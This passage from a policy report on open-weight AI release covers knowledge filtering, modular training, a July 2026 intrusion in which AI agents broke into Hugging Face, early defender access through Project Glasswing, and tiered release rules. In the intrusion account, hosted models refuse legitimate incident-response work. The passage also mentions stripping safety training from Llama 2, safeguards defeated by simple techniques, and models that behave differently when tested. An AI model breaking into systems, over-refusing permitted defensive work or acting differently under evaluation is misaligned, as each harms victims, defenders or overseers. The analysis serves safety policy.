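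AISI staff worked on both this study and *Deep Ignorance*, so the less favourable result did not come from opponents of filtering. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering protein models is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary. Undoing the filter did take more resources in larger models, so filtering might become a real obstacle in much larger ones, but nobody has tested that.

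### Modular training

Filtering removes dangerous knowledge for every user, including a vaccine laboratory with a good reason to use it. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for such users, but that would roughly double the cost. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper way to get both versions. The company AE Studio developed the method, called GRAM, in collaboration with Anthropic. Amodei's reply for Anthropic cited this research as a possible way to make open models safer.

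For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model. When the training text is about virology, the model uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word. Training on this text always updates the module but updates the general weights only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. After training, the developer can delete the module and publish the rest, while keeping the complete model for approved users.

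The main experiment used models with 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the uncommon programming language Lisp. A developer can switch each module on or off separately, which gives 16 models from one training run. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and barely affected general performance. GRAM also matched filtering in tests at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

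GRAM did better than filtering when the labels on the training data were incomplete. With half of the labels missing, a filtered model still learned a good deal about the sensitive subjects from unlabelled documents. It predicted text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85 per cent of its training. A GRAM model with its modules deleted did only as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60 per cent. This advantage is useful because no developer can label billions of documents perfectly. But the researchers removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier might repeatedly miss the same kind of document.

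Deleting a module can also leave a lot behind, as the figure of 60 per cent shows. Much of the remaining ability is probably general, since a model can predict many of the words in a virology paper without knowing any virology. The tests measured only text prediction, so they do not show how much practical help the remaining model could give. An attacker would care about the model's absolute ability in the removed subjects, and Roland and colleagues say in their summary that larger models are still better at these subjects than smaller ones, even though they fall further behind an ordinary model of the same size.

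The tamper-resistance test was also mild. The attacker retrained each model on about half a million tokens, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, and the researchers expect a larger attack to succeed at least partly. They also do not know how the method interacts with the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

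Modular training would only partly satisfy open-access advocates. The public version would be as free to download and adapt as any other open model, but the developer would keep a better version and decide who could use it, which is the kind of dependence Matthan fears for India. For safety advocates, the drawback is that the complete model would be a valuable target for thieves, because it would contain everything the public version lacks.

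### Why cybersecurity is harder to remove

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. Much of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon fits this description. A model can help a student with cell biology, or a doctor with common infections, without being trained on papers about how particular mutations help a virus spread through the air. The boundary between dangerous and harmless knowledge is not sharp, but a developer can remove many of those papers and still have a useful product.

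Hacking depends much more on general skill. A programmer repairing a flaw and an attacker exploiting it both have to understand how the program handles its data, which input makes it fail and what happens next. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a set of 430 tasks based on known flaws, divides the work into analysing a flaw, writing a short program that demonstrates it, and writing one that exploits it. A company testing its own software and a criminal planning an attack might make the same request for the demonstration program.

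Removing published attack programs and guides to breaking into networks would probably make a weak model less useful to criminals. But a strong programming model could work out many attacks from the code itself, and removing its ability to read and write code would make it useless for one of the main things people want from open models. The failures of gpt-oss at hacking came mostly from weak general skills, which also suggests that hacking ability depends largely on those skills.

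A model with dangerous knowledge removed can still use information supplied in the prompt, and this weakness is also worse for cybersecurity than for work on viruses. An attacker can often give the model a program's code and the error messages from each failed attempt, and the model can then test another idea within seconds. Someone working on a virus has to do slow, difficult laboratory work to learn whether an answer was right, and the model may not have the facts needed to explain a failure.

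GRAM's cybersecurity module does not solve this problem. Its training data consisted of academic papers about security, while ordinary code stayed in the general training data. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting such papers, but the researchers did not test whether it could find or exploit software flaws. The Lisp module shows that a developer can separate one rare programming language, which is much easier than separating attack from defence in widely used languages. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that some abilities may overlap too much for any method to separate, as does Anthropic.

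Filtering is therefore a reasonable compromise for biological weapons but a poor one for hacking. A developer worried about hacking has to rely more on measures that give defenders time to fix their software.

### What biologists would lose

Filtering may leave a model's general ability intact and still make it less useful to biologists. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of harmless biology with high-school and college questions, but they left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped too much with the material they were trying to remove. The test therefore did not measure the loss to virologists, who are among the people most likely to be affected.

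In the protein study, filtering out viruses hurt predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, far more than those about most other viruses. Predictions about influenza's family hardly changed. In the tests of sequence prediction, most of the damage was to predictions about viruses that infect humans but are not on the researchers' list of especially dangerous ones. Filtering could therefore deprive an HIV researcher of a useful tool while barely affecting someone interested in influenza. One reason for the uneven effect is that the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses to begin with, so another type of model might show a different pattern.

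Narrower filters can preserve more useful knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues compared removing every virus and its close relatives with removing only viruses that infect humans. In models with 650 million weights, the broader filter removed 42 times as many entries but increased the overall loss on viral proteins by only about 60 per cent. They also found that removing some viral families had little effect on the others. A developer could use this to protect research on harmless viruses, such as those that infect only bacteria.

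Biologists could also restore some of the missing knowledge themselves. An advantage of open weights is that a laboratory could give the model its own papers in the prompt or fine-tune it on its own data, on computers that no outsider can see. But this works because the safeguard is weak, and anyone else with the same papers or data could do the same. If suppression or a better method made retraining much harder, it would be harder for legitimate laboratories too, and they would have to apply for a complete version. The developer cannot make the knowledge easy for biologists to restore and hard for everyone else unless someone controls who gets the data.

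### Who decides what to remove

Developers currently make this decision themselves, usually in private. O'Brien and colleagues found that several companies had mentioned filtering harmful material, but none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. OpenAI, for example, said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the data for gpt-oss but did not publish the details. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that the large companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." She attributed their secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

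The academic work does not settle where the boundary should be either. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing set of test questions as their target without trying to define which knowledge is too dangerous to publish. Their list of terms came from another company's model, and their strict filter removed documents based on two words, so it could easily remove an ordinary article about preventing food poisoning. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because it was convenient to measure, and nobody proposes removing medical knowledge from real models.

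A company that decides alone what to remove may remove too little, because filtering takes effort and could make its product worse. It may also remove too much, because dropping a whole subject is easier than defending a decision to keep part of it. Governments could use the same technique to remove political history or criticism of officials. Open-access advocates could reasonably refuse to support a filtering rule that did not limit which subjects could be removed.

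A better arrangement would let an independent group that includes working virologists set a short list of subjects to remove, naming the harm each could cause. The developer would publish the list and the share of documents it removed, but could keep the documents themselves private, as EleutherAI and AISI did even though they released their code and models. Outside testers could then retrain the model on the missing subjects and report how much effort it took to restore the knowledge, along with any loss in neighbouring fields. They would need access to the weights before release, but not to all of the company's training data.

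The group would have to decide early, because filtering and modular training both take place while the developer is building the model. If a test found a new danger the week before release, the developer would have to pay to train the model again or fall back on unlearning. Models that are already public would also keep their knowledge, so developers have to start filtering before open models become capable enough to help with a particular weapon.

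## The Hugging Face intrusion and early access for defenders

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an OpenAI model evaluation, as OpenAI (2026) later confirmed. When Hugging Face investigated, the closed models it tried first refused to help, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2. Developers cannot easily filter hacking ability out of a model, so defenders need some other advantage over attackers, and many people cited this case to argue that open weights provide one.

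The attackers' log contained more than 17,000 events, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The investigators wanted AI agents to read the log, reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. They had to submit large amounts of real attack code, and the closed-model providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and the credentials inside the company. Hugging Face did not name the closed models at first, but Fortune (2026) reports that a later account identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

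### What the refusals show

The case shows that safeguards can block a legitimate defender during an incident. David Sacks, the White House adviser, concluded from it that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising that before an incident, defenders choose and check a model they can run themselves. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

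The case does not show that open release helps defenders on balance, because the main attacker, according to OpenAI's investigation, was an unreleased internal model running with reduced safeguards. Commey (2026) also points out in a single-author preprint, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, that nobody has run a matched comparison, so it is unclear how often hosted models refuse this kind of work, how long an exemption would have taken, or how much GLM-5.2 contributed to the result.

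Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it has AI engineers and suitable hardware. One reader of its disclosure asked whether a company without an expensive server could do the same with a much smaller model. The question matters more as open models get larger. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI processors, and few hospitals own that many.

The closed models refused the work, and using them would have meant Hugging Face sending sensitive data to another company. Open weights solved both problems. A provider can fix the refusals by lifting some safeguards for verified defenders. Confidentiality is harder because the model has to run on the defender's own machines, but a developer could supply a copy under contract without publishing the weights.

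### From GPT-2 to Project Glasswing

The case suggests a compromise in which the developer first gives selected organisations access to a model so they can find and repair flaws in their software, and later publishes the weights. Open-access advocates accept a delay, and safety advocates accept that the weights will eventually be released.

Software security already works in a similar order. A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the software's maintainers and keeps the details private for 90 days or until about 45 days after a patch, whichever comes first. This gives the maintainers time to repair the flaw, and the deadline discourages them from ignoring it.

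OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It published smaller versions first and, by Commey's count, released the largest set of weights 264 days after announcing the model. This is a precedent for a delay that ended in open release, but a weaker one for giving defenders a head start, because the main concern was misleading text, and software patches can't protect readers from that. The delay mostly gave researchers time to look for misuse.

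Anthropic's Project Glasswing, by contrast, gives defenders a head start with repairs they can make, but it does not end in open release. Nolan (2026) reported that it launched on 7 April, when Anthropic gave a group of technology and security companies access to Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, a published account of its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic explained that it decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities. The launch partners listed in Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* include Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

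In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, Anthropic said it would make models of this class generally available once it had much stronger safeguards, which no developer then had. It meant a hosted service and never promised to publish the weights. By November the public could pay to use Fable, which Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos with stronger safeguards. Fable passes sensitive requests about hacking and biology to a weaker Opus model. Vetted organisations can use Mythos, which lacks some of those safeguards.

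For an open-access advocate, Glasswing is only a partial compromise, because the public eventually got most of the model's abilities but cannot download the model.

Other developers could end the defenders' head start within months. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many competitors to have similar models within six to twelve months (December 2026 to June 2027), and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Open models have recently lagged by four to seven months, which would put an open equivalent earlier, between August and November 2026, although they may take longer to match a jump this large.

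### How quickly defenders made repairs

Finding flaws turned out to be the easy part. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Mozilla controls its own code and employs people to repair it, but much open-source software depends on volunteers, whose repairs came more slowly. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic noted that most of the usual 90-day disclosure period still remained, but also that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

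Five months later there was still a large backlog. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, including those of low severity:

| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some without outside review | 5,087 |
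| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the reported flaws. Many of the reports were recent, so this percentage does not show how long a typical repair takes. It also does not show how many users have installed the patches, and users remain exposed until they do. The earlier step of reporting flaws may be the most revealing, since only 1,862 of the 6,009 flaws that outside firms had confirmed had gone on to maintainers through that route. Anthropic says that human review limits how many it can report.

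Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck is more critical. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), he counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public list, 15 of them added since September, and found 1,654 duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) confirms that duplicates caused some of its totals to fall in November. Garrity and Anthropic count fixes differently, but both totals are small compared with the number of flaws found.

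Garrity also complains that Glasswing shifts work onto the volunteers it was supposed to help. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. By early November he had examined 34 and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability, while six were real but minor. Anthropic had sent thousands of unreviewed reports directly to maintainers, many of whom had asked for everything it found. In October it introduced a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the findings themselves.

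These results weaken the case for giving defenders access first, but they don't eliminate it. Hundreds of flaws now have patches that will still protect people when a comparable open model appears. But access to a model does little for a maintainer who has no time to act on what it finds. Most of the money Anthropic promised was for using its model, which can write patches as well as find flaws. Paying more people to check and install those patches might have protected more software.

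### Who gets verified access

After the June expansion, Glasswing had about 200 participants. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It chose the new participants by how much harm an attack on them could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

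This is a sensible way to ration access, because a repair to a common piece of software protects everyone who installs it, including organisations that Anthropic never admitted. It works less well for a local hospital whose main weakness is an old server with the wrong settings. The company that made the server's software cannot find that problem remotely, and the hospital is too small to qualify for access.

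Location also affects which defenders have to wait for access. All of the launch partners were American. In June, BT became the first British company to join publicly (Hale, 2026, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*). India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, was a candidate that month and got access later in the year. The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* reports that the agency has run only small experiments, because officials do not want to send sensitive government data to an outside company's servers. Open weights would remove this difficulty, as they did for Hugging Face. The American government could also cut off a foreign agency's access, as it tried to do with its June order against foreign users.

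Verifying a user's identity does not establish that the user will only defend. The Indian Express cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. Other governments may reasonably doubt that such a programme is purely defensive and may prefer an open model that no American agency controls.

Individual security professionals can also apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which was running by May. It lets them work without some of the usual safeguards if they have a legitimate purpose, such as testing a client's network. This helps people who apply in advance, but an organisation under attack may need permission within minutes.

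Commey suggests two arrangements for such emergencies. An operator of critical infrastructure could keep a vetted model on its own machines without the developer having to publish the model. Or a provider could offer an emergency mode to identified responders. The provider would approve each case separately, keep the work in an isolated system, record it in logs that nobody can secretly alter, and review it afterwards. It would also have to test what happens if an attacker steals a responder's login, since the attacker would then have access to a model with fewer safeguards.

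Either arrangement would have dealt with the refusals at Hugging Face, but only the first would have kept all the data inside the company. Neither would give ordinary users the benefits of downloading a model, so open-access advocates would probably see them as improvements to closed models rather than a substitute for a release date.

### Whom a restriction delays

A developer usually withholds a model to delay attackers, but the restriction delays defenders too. Commey's model compares the two delays. Sophisticated attackers might steal a capable closed model, distill it, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a comparable foreign release. Defenders can use some of these routes, but a small company will not steal weights and may lack the staff to adapt a foreign model. If attackers find substitutes faster, the restriction delays defenders more than attackers.

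Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate. In the baseline, the rate is 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 a year for defenders, so they wait an average of 1.05 and 1.43 years respectively. The probability that a group with rate *r* still has no substitute after *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*). After one year, this is *e*^(−0.95), or 0.39, for the attackers and *e*^(−0.70), or 0.50, for the defenders.

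Open release gives the model to everyone, so it adds exactly what each group would otherwise have lacked. If the model is equally useful to all of them, and having it counts as 1, the results after one year are as follows:

| Group | Expected capability without release | Added by release |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Opportunists with no other route | About 0 | Nearly 1 |

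In Commey's baseline, defenders gain more than sophisticated attackers (0.47 against 0.43), which supports the case for open access. The model in that baseline is about 16 per cent more useful for attack than for defence. The defenders' advantage is fairly small, and it disappears if that figure rises to about 28 per cent.

The opportunists gain the most. They would misuse a model they could download but would never steal one or pay a smuggler for access. How much their gain matters depends on the harm they can do with it. If a given amount of capability does as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in sophisticated attackers' hands, defenders gain 0.11 more than those attackers. The opportunists would cancel this advantage if they were only about 11 per cent as harmful as the sophisticated attackers, even before accounting for irreversibility.

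So the model supports part of each side's argument. Open-access advocates are right that withholding an AI model may hurt defenders more than it hurts a foreign intelligence service, which loses nothing if it already has an equivalent. Safety advocates can reply that most potential criminals are not intelligence services, and that downloading the model may give them capabilities they would otherwise lack.

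The rates are guesses. AISI's comparisons show when developers released models of similar ability, but a model's release date does not show when a particular gang or hospital could use it. Commey treats the timing of release and the timing of use as separate quantities, and concludes that the available evidence is not enough to determine either rate. Someone who believes defenders are faster than attackers can use the same equations to reach the opposite conclusion. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds almost four times as much to the attackers' capability as to the defenders'.

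### The chance that a window works

A defender-first window gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. Commey derives the probability of this from the rate *m* at which selected defenders deploy their protection, the rate *s* at which attackers find substitutes, and the length *w* of the window in years.

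1. The probability density for defenders finishing at time *t* is *m* × *e*^(−*mt*).
2. The probability that attackers still have no substitute at that time is *e*^(−*st*).
3. Multiplying the two and integrating from 0 to *w* gives the chance of success: *m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*m* + *s*)*w*)).

The fraction is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the window never closed. The expression in the large brackets is the chance that either group finishes before the public release.

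For illustration, let defenders deploy at a rate of 2 a year, so that they take six months on average, and let the window also last six months. With the baseline rate of 0.95 for attackers, the fraction is 2/2.95, or 0.68, and the other expression is 0.77. Their product is about 0.52, so the defenders have a 52 per cent chance of an exclusive head start. Other speeds give quite different results:

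| Average time to deploy | Six-month window | One-year window | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 18 per cent | 26 per cent | 34 per cent |
| Six months | 52 per cent | 64 per cent | 68 per cent |
| Three months | 74 per cent | 80 per cent | 81 per cent |

Doubling the window from six months to a year raises the chance from 52 to 64 per cent. Halving the deployment time with a six-month window raises it to 74 per cent. Spending on reviewing and installing patches may therefore protect more people than a longer delay, and open-access advocates would have no reason to object to that spending.

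Even a permanent restriction gives slow defenders only a 34 per cent chance of finishing before attackers find a substitute. The chance is lower when attackers are faster. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, so a one-year window works about 11 per cent of the time and a longer one hardly helps.

Glasswing suggests that no single deployment rate describes all defenders. Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws within weeks, whereas many open-source projects had not patched theirs after months. An early-access window could therefore work for web browsers but fail for the software that runs a water plant. Commey's formula covers one representative group, so a real decision would require separate estimates for each group of defenders.

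The 52 per cent figure also leaves out some benefits and dangers. Commey does not count a repair that comes a week after attackers get a substitute as a success, although it still prevents every later attack on that flaw. Commey also does not include patches that fail or selected defenders who leak the model. Leaks become more likely as a developer admits more organisations, particularly if they hold copies of the weights.

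### Comparing release policies

Commey also compares four complete policies. The developer can keep the model closed, give defenders a head start and then publish it with safeguards, publish it at once with safeguards, or publish it with almost none. Each policy's score combines the benefits of access, the harm from attacks, a penalty for delay and a one-time penalty for publishing weights, which can't be withdrawn once they are public.

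Commey then repeated the comparison with 2,048 combinations of assumptions, first within a moderate range and later within a wider one. The scores below use the baseline assumptions, and a higher (less negative) score is better:

| Policy | Baseline score | Best policy, moderate range | Best policy, wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders first, then open with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3 per cent of cases | About 24 per cent |
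| Open at once with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6 per cent | 33.4 per cent |
| Closed | −1.459 | 18.3 per cent | 32.3 per cent |
| Open at once with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8 per cent | 10.6 per cent |

The defender-first policy performs slightly better than the alternatives under the baseline assumptions. Its best window is 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, and Commey warns against treating this length as a recommendation. A single company probably could not keep a head start for that long, because other open developers are only months behind.

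The percentages show how much of the chosen range favours each policy, not how likely each policy is to be right, and they change with the range. The closed policy wins in fewer than 8 per cent of cases in the narrowest range Commey tried and in almost a third in the widest. An analyst could make any of the leading policies look stronger by choosing the range.

As harm from opportunists rises from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest, the share of cases in which the closed policy wins rises from 2.5 to 38.2 per cent. That share falls from 31.5 to 6.5 per cent as the benefits of access increase. The attackers' speed matters less. The closed policy wins in 25.3 per cent of cases when they are slowest and 12.9 per cent when they are fastest. Two people who agree about how long a restriction delays attackers could therefore still disagree about the best policy, because one of them values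 private use and competition more.

Some baseline choices also affect the result. Commey gives open release with safeguards more than four times the annual access benefit of a closed service, which favours openness. But the baseline also penalises open release for being irreversible and includes no comparable risk of theft or political abuse for the closed service, which favours closure. It also assumes that everyone can use a published model immediately. Publishing at once with safeguards can beat the defender-first window if defenders start using the model faster than sophisticated attackers do, but the window keeps its advantage if attackers are faster.

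Safeguards do well in this comparison although anyone can remove them. Commey assumes in the baseline that they prevent 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13 per cent less useful to defenders. The 62 per cent figure may be too high, since an opportunist can download a version with the refusals already removed, and Commey does not model this separately. The harm from opportunists has a large effect on the results, so a developer should measure it before relying on the ranking.

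### Deciding when the window ends

Commey recommends tying a defender-first release to concrete results, such as tested patches, protection for important open-source software, and help for organisations that cannot install patches on their own. A developer would then publish the model when defenders were ready, which is safer than choosing a convenient date.

Open-access advocates have good reason to distrust such a condition, since the developer may profit from a longer delay. Thousands of flaws in open-source software still had no patch seven months after Glasswing began, so a condition requiring patches for nearly all of them might never be met. A fixed end date, which some proposals would write into law, prevents an endless delay but may come before the flaws are patched.

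A reasonable compromise is to set a release date in advance and let an independent body extend it once, briefly, if that body can name important repairs that defenders are about to finish. The developer would report each month how many flaws defenders had found, patched and removed from systems in use. If another developer published an equally capable model first, there would be little reason to keep waiting, and the first developer could release its model early.

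## Two proposed release rules: risk tiers and a fixed schedule

Written proposals for release rules also base release on either a safety condition or a date. Some would limit how openly a developer may release a model based on its measured risk. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, instead proposes that American developers publish weights on a regular schedule, after safety checks, in return for protection from antitrust law.

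### Release by measured risk

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers make a model only as open as they can show to be safe. Most models would remain freely downloadable. If a model exceeded a defined danger threshold but offered clear scientific benefits, its developer would let only credentialed researchers download it. Others might use it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where they could experiment with the model without getting its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any level of openness, which would leave most of the world without them.

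For evidence, they point to AISI's work on safety cases. In a safety case, a developer makes precise claims about a model's safety, supports them with test results, and explains why the results are sufficient. They also want testers to measure what open models can do in specific threat scenarios, which they consider the most urgent gap.

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 is more detailed. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.ai. It sorts open models into three zones:

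| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions that someone has stripped of refusals or fine-tuned for harm | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for reports of problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take extra measures | Releases the model in stages, to vetted researchers, to approved users or through a hosted service |
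| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a "red line" for a particular danger | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

The developer has to test the model after deliberate tampering, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and give auditors full access to its weights and internal workings. The developer also has to compare the model with existing tools and closed models. If it later changes the model's training data, architecture, available tools or release method, it should repeat the affected tests.

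To choose a zone, the developer considers where people will run the model, who might misuse it, the most dangerous things it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no formula, because they want the developer to judge all four factors together. They say a capability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open model than in a closed one, because nobody can control an open model after release.

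The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights. For closed models, its usual measures are identity checks, filters and monitoring, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that all three depend on the developer controlling access. A developer can therefore make a yellow model available to some people, but the model has to be safe enough for green before its weights are made public. The zone is still useful for holding a model back while its developer improves it or defenders prepare.

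### One model under the November framework

Suppose a company trains a model called Heron with 500 billion weights, and its main danger is hacking. The company might apply the framework as follows, with invented numbers:

1. Before training, it removes dangerous biological material from the data. It also estimates how much more dangerous Heron would be without its safeguards, a difference that tends to grow with a model's size.
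2. After training, Heron completes 15 per cent of a set of difficult attacks. Testers then remove its refusals and fine-tune it for hacking, and it completes 48 per cent. The company has to use the second figure.
3. The best existing open model scores 40 per cent after similar treatment, and the best closed model scores 65. Heron would therefore add eight points to what anyone can download.
4. Few criminals could fine-tune such a large model themselves. But a professional team could do so and post the result, so the company has to consider ordinary users of that version too.
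5. Many hospitals and small software projects still have unpatched flaws that Heron can find. The company decides that society could not yet absorb the risk and puts Heron in the yellow zone.
6. It gives Heron to vetted security firms, then offers a hosted version with filters, and delays publishing the weights.
7. Three months later, the security firms have helped repair the most serious flaws, and a rival has published an open model that scores 50. Heron still scores 48, but releasing it would now add much less risk. The company moves it to green and publishes the weights.

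A company that was more optimistic about hospitals could have chosen green at step 5 with the same test scores. The rival's release also made Heron look safer although it protected no one, and small increases in risk accumulate in this way. Tse and colleagues tell developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time, and the red lines set an absolute limit.

Their framework also requires less testing the further a model trails the closed frontier. A model that matches the frontier needs standard evaluations, while one "well below" it needs only simplified ones. This saves small developers money, but a model can trail the frontier by seven months and still be more dangerous than anything available the year before. Basing the amount of testing on what the model can do would be safer.

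Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 followed a path similar to Heron's. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. Tse and colleagues cite this as good practice. However, Anthropic's researchers found that simple techniques defeat GLM-5.3's safeguards. The staged release may have given defenders some time, but it did not make the safeguards durable.

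### Who sets the thresholds

Tse and colleagues take their red lines from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and leave the developer to apply them. This is practical, since the developer knows the model best and no international body currently applies such limits. But the developer also wants to release its product, which could bias its judgment about whether the model crosses a red line.

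Özcan and colleagues show what can happen when each company decides for itself how dangerous its models are. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined measure of general ability. R1 may still have been less dangerous, because general ability doesn't show how much a model helps with weapons. Without a common test, nobody outside the companies could tell whether the models differed in danger or the companies judged danger differently.

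*Beyond the Binary* would give the main role to government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. These specialists may disagree. The American National Academies and the research organisation RAND both concluded in 2025 that AI could not yet create a biological threat without considerable human expertise. But the Academies focused on specialised design tools and were fairly reassuring, whereas RAND examined general language models and warned of rapid progress towards expert ability. An institute relying only on the Academies' report might set a very different threshold from one relying only on RAND's.

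Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, compare three ways to assign models to tiers. Developers can assign tiers quickly but without independent checks. Legislatures have more authority but act slowly and tend to use crude measures. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, in which an independent body publishes the criteria and certifies each model.

The effect of their own tiers depends heavily on the criteria. Small models for learning would be open, models for research and business would be open or restricted depending on their ability, and models "at or near the frontier" would never be downloadable. A model goes in the highest tier indicated by any of four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in the field where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. One level of the autonomy scale covers systems that work for long periods with authority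 to act on a user's behalf, and such systems move towards the top tier even if their other scores are modest. Many open models could now work this way with suitable software. Depending on how strict the regulator is, the tiers might therefore end open release of most strong models or allow nearly all of them.

Open-access advocates worry about this kind of discretion. When two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, an early critic said it would not end open source but a regulator could later change the thresholds. thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, answered that no law can deal with catastrophic risks and also guarantee that anyone may publish any open model, whatever the government learns. This is correct, but a law could still limit the regulator's power by requiring it to publish reasons for a change, allow appeals, and give enough notice to developers who have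 already started training.

Large developers might also influence the thresholds. aicentral notes in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set a safety threshold can affect whether and when a competitor's model passes it. Closed developers should share what they know about dangerous capabilities but should not vote on the limit for open models.

### Whether the tests are good enough

Testers can already measure hacking ability fairly well, and the gpt-oss experiment showed how to estimate what an attacker could add by fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues are less confident about other measurements. They report that tests of tamper resistance can make safeguards look more durable than they are. Advanced models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so they may behave differently in use. Most evaluations also lack the systematic comparison with existing tools that the framework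 depends on.

Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights for under $200. A tier based only on tests of the original model would therefore be a poor guide to its risk after release. Even worst-case tests cover only known methods of attack, so the thresholds need a safety margin, which will keep some harmless models from the public.

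### Whether approved downloads stay contained

The November framework and the proposal by Özcan and colleagues would both let some people download a model that is not ready for release to everyone. An earlier version of this idea, "regulated source", attempted a middle course between open and closed release. A 2023 report by Seger and colleagues also recommended staged release and gated access for the most capable models.

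Özcan and colleagues compare approved downloads with biomedical collections such as the UK Biobank, which gives health data only to researchers who meet its security standards. The comparison supports the use of applications and contracts, but an AI model is a more tempting target than health records, which interest relatively few people. A capable model is useful to almost anyone who obtains a copy.

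In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for approval and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them. One leaked copy was enough to bypass the contracts and identity checks. The leak probably did little serious harm because LLaMA was weak by current standards, but a stronger model could have leaked in the same way.

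The risk increases quickly with the number of recipients. Suppose that each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a year, and that the chances are independent. The probability of at least one leak among *n* recipients is then 1 − 0.99^*n*:

| Recipients | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 per cent |
| 100 | 63 per cent |
| 500 | 99 per cent |

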